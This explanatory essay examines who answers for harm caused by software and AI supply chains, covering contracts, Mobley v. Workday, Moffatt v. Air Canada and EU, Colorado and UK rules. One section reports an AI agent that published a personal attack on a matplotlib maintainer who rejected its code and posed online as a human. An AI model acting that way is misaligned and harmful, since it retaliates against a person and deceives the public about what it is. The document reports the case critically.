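*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, sets out four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm involving computers. Software has many authors, which creates Thompson's problem of many hands. Programmers regard bugs as inevitable, so a fault can look like bad luck instead of somebody's mistake. People blame the computer and don't ask who was behind it. Software companies claim ownership of their programs while denying liability for the results.

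*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* revised the four barriers for machine learning in 2022. The many hands now include the people who collect training data and write the shared tools. It is harder to say what counts as a bug because people expect a learned model to be wrong some of the time. If a vendor promises 98% accuracy, it can treat a false demand as part of the other 2%. A system that seems to make its own choices is a more convincing scapegoat than a payroll program. Firms can now keep models and data secret as well as disclaim liability for them.

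Nguyen and colleagues object that researchers have mostly studied these barriers separately, although the barriers reinforce each other. At each boundary between firms, one of them can keep secrets, which makes errors harder to trace and blame easier to pass on. One engineer they interviewed compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier.

### How a supply chain separates knowledge from control

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its score with an assistant that reads each claimant's file and recommends whether to demand money. One company trains a general language model, the base model. Another fine-tunes it, training it further on old benefit cases. An integrator connects it to the agency's records and writes its standing instructions. The agency decides which claims the assistant reviews, and a caseworker reads the recommendations.

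The base model's developer can change the model but may not know that a benefits agency relies on it. The agency knows how a false demand affects a claimant and can stop sending such demands, but it can't inspect or repair the model.

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed who takes part in these supply chains and what each participant risks. They warn that an update to a base model can introduce new errors into a product without the deployer knowing about the update or being able to reverse it. A feature that works as intended can also harm the deployer. A shop's chatbot may refuse to discuss cleaning products or BB guns because the base model's developer considers those topics unsafe, and the shop may lose customers as a result.

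Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm: stopping it (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing it. In the original benefits case, a claimant would need recourse from the agency and repair from the data supplier. They expect people in her position to be sent from one support desk to another. They explain how this could happen but don't measure how often it does.

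David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often didn't think it was their job, or within their ability, to answer the questions in ethics guidelines. They tended to assume that this work belonged to people earlier or later in the supply chain.

This attitude comes partly from good engineering. Programmers divide software into modules so that someone working on one part can ignore the rest. But the false demands don't come from any single module. The vendor's score adds up its factors correctly, and the payroll file may be accurate enough for the uses its supplier intended.

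### Who pays under the contracts

Contracts decide how firms in the chain share a loss. The MIT licence, a short contract that covers much free software, lets anyone use, change or sell the code, provides it "as is", and disclaims all liability on the authors' behalf. That is reasonable for a programmer who gives her work away, since few people would publish code if any user could sue them. Similar terms are harder to defend when a vendor charges for its product.

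Commercial contracts often contain three other terms. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, commonly to a year's fees. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims. An audit right lets a customer inspect the supplier's records or tests.

Suppose the payroll file's double counting leads the agency to send false demands to 2,000 people. It has to pay each of them £500 in compensation and spend £300 rechecking each case, which comes to £1.6 million. (It must also refund whatever they paid, but that was never its money.) The agency pays the vendor £400,000 a year, and the vendor pays the data supplier £30,000. Each contract caps liability at a year's fees. Even if the agency proves that the vendor broke its contract, and the vendor proves the same about the supplier, the loss falls like this:

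| Party | Pays out | Recovers | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | £1,600,000 | £400,000 | £1,200,000 |
| Vendor | £400,000 | £30,000 | £370,000 |
| Data supplier | £30,000 | – | £30,000 |

The supplier made the error and was the only party that knew about it, but it bears less than 2% of the loss. If correcting the file costs £100,000, the supplier saves money by leaving it uncorrected. The vendor would gain by paying for the correction itself, but it doesn't know the file is wrong. An audit right would help only if it covered the supplier's records and someone used it.

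An indemnity can also shift the loss back to the customer. If the claimants sued the vendor and won their £1 million, the vendor might recover it from the agency, provided the agency had agreed to cover claims arising from its use of the score. Customers can't always refuse such terms. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a few companies supply most of the large models, so they can offer non-negotiable contracts that disclaim responsibility.

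The caps don't bind the claimant, because she didn't sign either contract. But to sue the vendor, she needs a law that gives her a claim against it, such as product liability or, for some job applicants, discrimination law.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's software to collect and screen applications. None hired him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another company turned him down for a role that closely matched the contract work he was already doing there. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

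American discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants to it.

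Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about an imaginary vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If vendors were not liable as agents, apparently nobody would be. Lin thought the word "agent" was there to close this gap, and that otherwise companies could escape liability by saying they had handed hiring over to someone else, or to AI.

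Lin did not think it mattered that software did the screening. In an earlier case, a benefits administrator had used mortality tables that gave men higher pensions than women, and the court asked only what task the employer had delegated. Under Workday's argument, Lin wrote, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

Lin's reasoning doesn't cover every vendor. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the employer chose the rule. Workday allegedly did more than supply a tool of that kind. It claimed on its website that it could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". On Lin's reasoning, a vendor is easier to sue if its software helps to make the decision than if it only applies the customer's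 rule, whereas Matthias thought that learning machines would leave nobody responsible. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling similarly focused on the company whose score the bank followed, rather than on the bank that formally made the decision.

In its 2024 order, the court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. It dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending that effect. The remaining federal claims concern disparate impact, which does not require intent.

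In May 2025 the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley invite others to join his age claim. The order covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

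Workday lost several more arguments in 2026. It argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, as two appeals courts elsewhere have held, but Lin disagreed, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the rulings). In June she had allowed claims under California law, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

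More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), on 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and to refuse to certify wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer switches on and configures the features and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

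### Who holds the evidence

Workday may be right that its AI never scored many of these people. The plaintiffs have had great difficulty finding out.

| Evidence | Who has it | How the plaintiffs can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers turned on the AI features | Workday | From Workday, which can see this |
| Applicants' scores and records, including clues to their age | Workday stores them, but the employers own them | From the employers |
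| Workday's bias tests | Workday | They can't, because the tests are privileged |
| Workday's reports on its own workforce | Workday | From Workday, by court order |

In 2025 Lin expected Workday to be able to identify the people who should receive a notice. Workday's contracts forbid it to look at applicants' confidential data, except under a court order. A year later the plaintiffs wanted the same sort of data as evidence, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make Workday produce it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that she reasoned the exception did not give Workday a legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that under Workday's contract the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. But when the plaintiffs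 subpoenaed employers, some told them to ask Workday.

Beeler also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done for legal advice. Workday had told the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but she held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. The plaintiffs did get Workday's reports on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools for its hiring, so the reports might show whether it knew of differences between groups.

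Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. A possible defence, as with blameless reviews, is that firms might otherwise not test at all. But a privileged test lets a company learn that its tool harms older applicants while nobody outside the company can find out.

Some evidence may never have existed. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs asked for records showing which demographic groups were represented in the data Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday said no such records existed, and Judge Beeler accepted this in the discovery order.

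Workday offers some evidence that its AI was not the cause. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people join such a lawsuit after many rejections and would report them from both kinds of employer.

A better test would compare interview rates for older and younger applicants. Suppose employers that use the feature interview 10% of applicants under forty and 5% of those forty or over, while employers that have it turned off interview 10% and 8%. The feature would then look suspicious, although the employers that chose to use it might also differ in other ways. This comparison requires applicants' ages, which are not in the data the plaintiffs have obtained, so their expert did not analyse age.

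### The agent whose operator nobody could find

Mobley knew whom to sue, but the person behind an AI agent can be hard to identify. In 2026 an agent running on the free program OpenClaw offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library. When one of the maintainers who look after the library's code rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him, faster than anyone could have intervened. Nguyen and colleagues report that the agent's operator could not be identified for over a week.

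The agent had its own blog and accounts on GitHub and X, where it passed as a human "scientific coding specialist". Its operator didn't have to invent this persona, because OpenClaw's default template describes an agent as "becoming someone" and not a chatbot. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked to its blog and not to his version of events. Elish expects blame to fall on the nearest human, and the only human visible in this case was the maintainer, who was the victim.

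A log on the operator's computer could have shown what the operator had asked for and whether anyone had approved the post. This matters for blame, because ordering an attack is worse than leaving an agent unsupervised. But nobody could ask for the log before finding the operator. If the agent used a commercial model, the provider might have had an account name and payment details, but there would have been no such record if the model ran on the operator's own machine.

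An identifier on every post would have shown readers immediately that software had written it. Tracing a post to a person would also require a register of who runs which agent. GitHub, for instance, could require contact details from anyone who opens an account for an agent, keep those details private and forward complaints. The maintainer might not have needed the operator's name on the first day if he could have reached someone able to switch the agent off.

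Dishonest operators could give false details, or register their agents as people, which OpenClaw's template makes easy. Checking everyone's identity would catch more of these operators, but it would also end anonymity for programmers who have done nothing wrong. And a register can't be used to determine how much operators are to blame for attacks they never requested.

Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions of unaccountability in this case. The chain included OpenClaw's developers, model providers, add-on developers, the platforms and the operator, all connected by an MIT licence. But they also write that the operator could have prevented the attack. Someone could therefore have answered for it from the start, but for over a week nobody knew who the operator was.

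### Complexity and choice

Some of the difficulty comes from the technology. An engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that a problem in ordinary software can be traced to line 300 of a file, whereas AI systems are probabilistic. Hopkins and colleagues add that when developers train one model on another's output, nobody can reliably trace a result to its original source, because many sources could have produced the same output.

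But most of the information the plaintiffs and the maintainer lacked was ordinary, such as an applicant's age or an operator's name. People had decided not to record, collect or share it. A computer scientist in the same set of interviews said companies treat even the uses of their AI almost as a trade secret. Hopkins and colleagues stress that people designed these supply chains and could design them differently.

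Good records would still leave some hard cases. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations from the agency's assistant jumps from 2% to 5% one Monday. Over the weekend, the base model's developer had released an update and the integrator had rewritten the instructions. Both kept their old versions, so an analyst runs the same 10,000 cases through every combination of old and new model and instructions.

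| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 2% wrong | 2% wrong |
| New base model | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |

Each firm can now prove that its change was harmless by itself. More records wouldn't reveal a single culprit, because the errors come from the two changes combined. With ten changes instead of two, the analyst would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to test.

If the agency's contract gave it notice of updates and the right to delay them, it could still have tested the new combination on old cases before using it on claimants, and it should answer for not doing so. If the updates arrived unannounced, the agency had no chance to test them, and the two firms should have to explain why they released them without notice.

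## Laws that fix responsibility in advance

An analyst can prove that an error happened only because two firms' changes combined, and still not know which firm should pay. A legislature can decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. It can stop organisations from blaming their software, hold the software's maker liable without proof of carelessness, give deployers specific duties, or require them to name a person who will be responsible.

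### Barring the excuse that the software did it

On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. This was wrong, as a page the chatbot linked to made clear. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada gave him no refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

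According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, like any other page, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

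Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation by showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the arguments the tribunal heard were thin. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among legal academics, noted that an employee had represented the airline because this tribunal generally doesn't allow lawyers. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. A better-prepared company could bring the contract, or put a warning beside its chatbot and argue that nobody should have relied on the chatbot's answers. The tribunal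 never found out whether the chatbot followed a script or used a machine-learning model, and its reasoning would apply to either.

California has put a similar principle into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

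The statute is narrow because claimants must still prove their case, which usually means showing that the defendant failed to use ordinary care. Californians were already responsible for injuries caused by such a failure, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. Defendants can also still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, and blame any other person or entity. An agency could therefore blame its vendor, and the vendor could blame its data supplier.

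Defendants can no longer use the excuse that the model acted by itself, but they may be able to argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. This is the most likely way for the old excuse to return. Courts will have to decide what a defendant should have foreseen. An agency will often escape liability if the court asks whether it should have foreseen a particular false demand, but rarely if the court asks whether it should have foreseen the total number of false demands in a year.

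### Making the maker pay without proof of fault

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes liability without requiring proof of carelessness. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, including software that learns, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

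The manufacturer is liable for a defective product, and so is the maker of a defective component. If these firms are outside the EU, the injured person can claim against an importer or certain other firms in the supply chain. When several firms are liable, each owes the full amount, so the injured person doesn't have to work out their shares. A contract can't take away the right to claim. A deployer is normally liable only if it has substantially modified the product.

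The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Proving a defect in a learned model could be very hard for someone who has never seen the model, so the directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once she has shown that her claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. Such rules would have been useful to the plaintiffs suing Workday, but their case is about discrimination, which the directive doesn't cover.

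These rules also address part of Matthias's argument. A manufacturer can't escape liability merely because a defect appeared after the sale, if the defect came from software or updates that the manufacturer still controlled. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning. But countries may let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A manufacturer may also argue that a model with a 2% error rate is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and that one bad output doesn't make it defective.

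The directive's biggest limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so it doesn't compensate for financial loss alone. Someone who paid £2,400 that she didn't owe would have no claim against the vendor for that alone, though she might have one if the false debt had made her clinically depressed.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. To help people bringing fault-based claims under national law, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October. People with purely financial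 losses therefore still depend on each country's ordinary liability rules.

### Giving duties to the deployer

Compensation comes after the harm, while duties on deployers are meant to prevent some of it and to give the person affected enough information to challenge a decision.

The EU's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Deployers must assign oversight of these systems to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it is used on them. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role, in addition to their rights under the GDPR.

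Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, a category that covers benefits decisions. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the act will take full effect in 2028.

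The act doesn't give the claimant compensation, but she can complain to a regulator. Each country decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities. Organisations can also avoid the act by using software outside its definition of AI, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging and Michigan's fraud rules would probably have fallen outside the definition, even though they did far more damage than most models trained on data have.

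Colorado defines the technology more broadly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers computation, with or without machine learning, that uses personal data to produce a score, recommendation or other output for decisions about people. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 act that never came into force. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the earlier act's duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the start, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date.

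Under the new law, a deployer must tell people that it uses such technology in important decisions. If the technology materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer must give her a plain description of the technology's role within 30 days. She can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data it used. She can also correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review".

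Green found that none of the policies he collected defined "meaningful" precisely. Colorado's law comes closer. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and the training to review it, must consider the available primary evidence, and must know the main factors behind the system's output without defaulting to it. A caseworker who sees only a score of 83 could not meet this definition. But the deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives an organisation with a large caseload an obvious argument for refusing one.

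Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's new rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January, apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can therefore stay outside them by employing a reviewer who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. Colorado's law applies even if software only assists a person, so adding a reviewer does not exempt a business from it.

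Colorado's law also requires developers to notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. That would help an agency whose assistant becomes less accurate over a weekend, though a notice might count as reasonable even if it arrived on the Monday, after the change.

Enforcement is the weak part. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law gives no new right to sue to people who never receive the explanation they are owed. The attorney general must usually give the deployer 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks correction is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

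The law also excludes technologies used to prevent fraud, so a benefits agency could argue that its fraud score is exempt. Agencies may be especially keen to argue this because fraud scores are the systems most likely to anger claimants.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to August 2026 and the public hearing to 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the department had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and he asked for a binding delay of at least twelve months. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger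 rules. The department's promise should worry claimants too, because most errors in the benefits case are neither egregious nor intentional.

Australia's plans also cover simple software because they grew out of Robodebt. The Royal Commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also asked the government to consider a body that could audit such systems. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, in 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024.

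A more modest change is due on 10 December 2026. Government agencies and many private organisations will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make, and what personal information the programs use. A Robodebt recipient could have learned from such a policy that a computer was involved, but not that averaging her pay was unlawful.

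Australian law already made someone responsible for every automated welfare decision by treating a decision by the department's computer as a decision by the department's secretary. This formally gave recipients someone to appeal against, but neither the secretary nor anyone else examined each debt.

### Naming a person in advance

British banking regulators try to give the named person more than a nominal role. Their Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, followed a parliamentary commission's finding that top bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that no important activity is left without a responsible manager.

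If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that activity, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A manager who supervised sensibly can therefore avoid a penalty, even if the outcome was terrible. Parliament had originally legislated to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this requirement after banks objected. The law is close to Thompson's proposal to designate overseers in advance.

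The most relevant case for automated decisions involves ordinary banking software. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customer records to a new platform, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Another company in the same banking group had built the platform with many subcontractors. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise this outsourcing. He had too easily accepted the company's assurances that it was ready. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

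Abarca could not defend himself by saying that a supplier had built the system, which makes the regime attractive for a benefits agency with a vendor and a data supplier. But the fine came five years after the failure, and the bank compensated customers through a separate process.

There is little good evidence on whether the regime improved conduct. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey did not compare them with banks outside the regime. Regulators have rarely fined senior managers, which could mean that managers became more careful or that regulators seldom pursue them.

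The paperwork is easier to demonstrate. Banks must maintain the statements and maps, apply for approvals, and certify each year that thousands of less senior staff are fit for their jobs. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant to halve the regime's burden while keeping the principle of individual responsibility. The statements are useful because a manager who has signed one saying she is responsible for outsourcing can't later claim it was somebody else's job, but annual certificates for junior traders are probably less useful.

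### Whether these laws would do more harm than good

Businesses often warn that strict rules will make them abandon useful systems. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected Colorado's 2024 act to drive companies away from the state. Nobody can check the prediction, because the legislature replaced the act before it took effect. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent changes mostly bought time.

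This objection is strongest against laws that treat a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. The benefits model, for example, cuts false demands from 40,000 a year to 20,000. If the agency had to pay £500 for each false demand from software but nothing for one from a caseworker, using the model would cost it £10 million a year in compensation. Going back to caseworkers would save that money but double the number of people who get false demands.

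The remedy is to apply the same liability whether or not an organisation uses AI. The tribunal in Moffatt did this when it treated the chatbot like any other page on the airline's website. Colorado's law provides that using automated technology doesn't excuse anyone from existing legal duties. If an organisation drops a system because of rules like these, the system probably did more harm than good. Amsterdam lost little by dropping its welfare model, which was no better than its caseworkers.

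Disclosure duties are harder to defend in this way because they apply only to automation. A small charity has to write notices about its software but not about its staff's prejudices. The best defence is that people can already ask a caseworker for her reasons, but they may not know that software has scored them.

A named officer could also become a scapegoat, or "moral crumple zone". TSB's board had approved the timetable Abarca was working to, and a review commissioned by the bank criticised the board as well. Naming an officer is fair only if she can delay a launch, inspect the supplier and spend money on tests. The banking regime gives managers some protection because regulators consider what was reasonable in their position. A government department that copied the job title without this test, or without those powers, would be appointing someone to take the blame and resign when a system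 failed.

An organisation can also treat compliance as a substitute for judgement. The benefits manager could publish every notice, keep all the logs and train his caseworkers, yet still give them eight minutes per case. Colorado's lawmakers anticipated part of this problem and provided that compliance with the new duties is no defence under other laws, but they could not make anyone read the logs. Green proposes that agencies prove their human oversight works before they rely on it. That requirement would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, because agencies would have to show how many planted errors their reviewers had caught.

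### The benefits case under each law

Suppose each of these laws had applied to the invented agency when it sent the demand for £2,400.

| Law | What it would have given the claimant | What would have gone wrong anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on blaming the software | The agency could not blame the score in court | She would have to prove carelessness and a loss, after the appeal body had already cancelled the debt |
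| Liability without fault | A claim against the vendor, if a defect in the score had made her ill | No compensation for the false debt itself |
| Duties like Colorado's | The source of the wage data, a way to correct it and perhaps a proper review | The agency might claim the fraud exemption, and she could not sue over a missing notice |
| A named senior manager | Nothing directly, but an official with a personal reason to test bought-in data | A regulator might act years later, or never |

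Liability of either kind does little for her because her financial loss is small. Few people would sue over the hours they spent on an appeal, so an agency that sends thousands of small false demands faces less risk in court than a manufacturer that badly injures one person. A fixed payment for every false demand, without proof of fault or loss, would help her more. At £100 each, 20,000 false demands would cost the agency £2 million. But if it paid only the one in ten people who appealed, the cost would fall to £200,000, so the law would also have to make the agency find the others.

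A list of data sources might have helped her most, because it would have shown her which record to dispute. But the agency would not have learned from that one correction that the file double-counted other people's wages too.

The data supplier already knew this. Colorado requires developers to disclose known limitations, and a firm that makes a component for such a system can count as a developer. But the law exempts a firm whose component is used in the system without its actual knowledge. The supplier didn't know that demands for money depended on its file, so it would have had no duty to warn anyone and a reason not to ask what its customers did with the data. A named manager at the agency could have asked the supplier what errors it knew about, and would have had to explain why if she hadn't.
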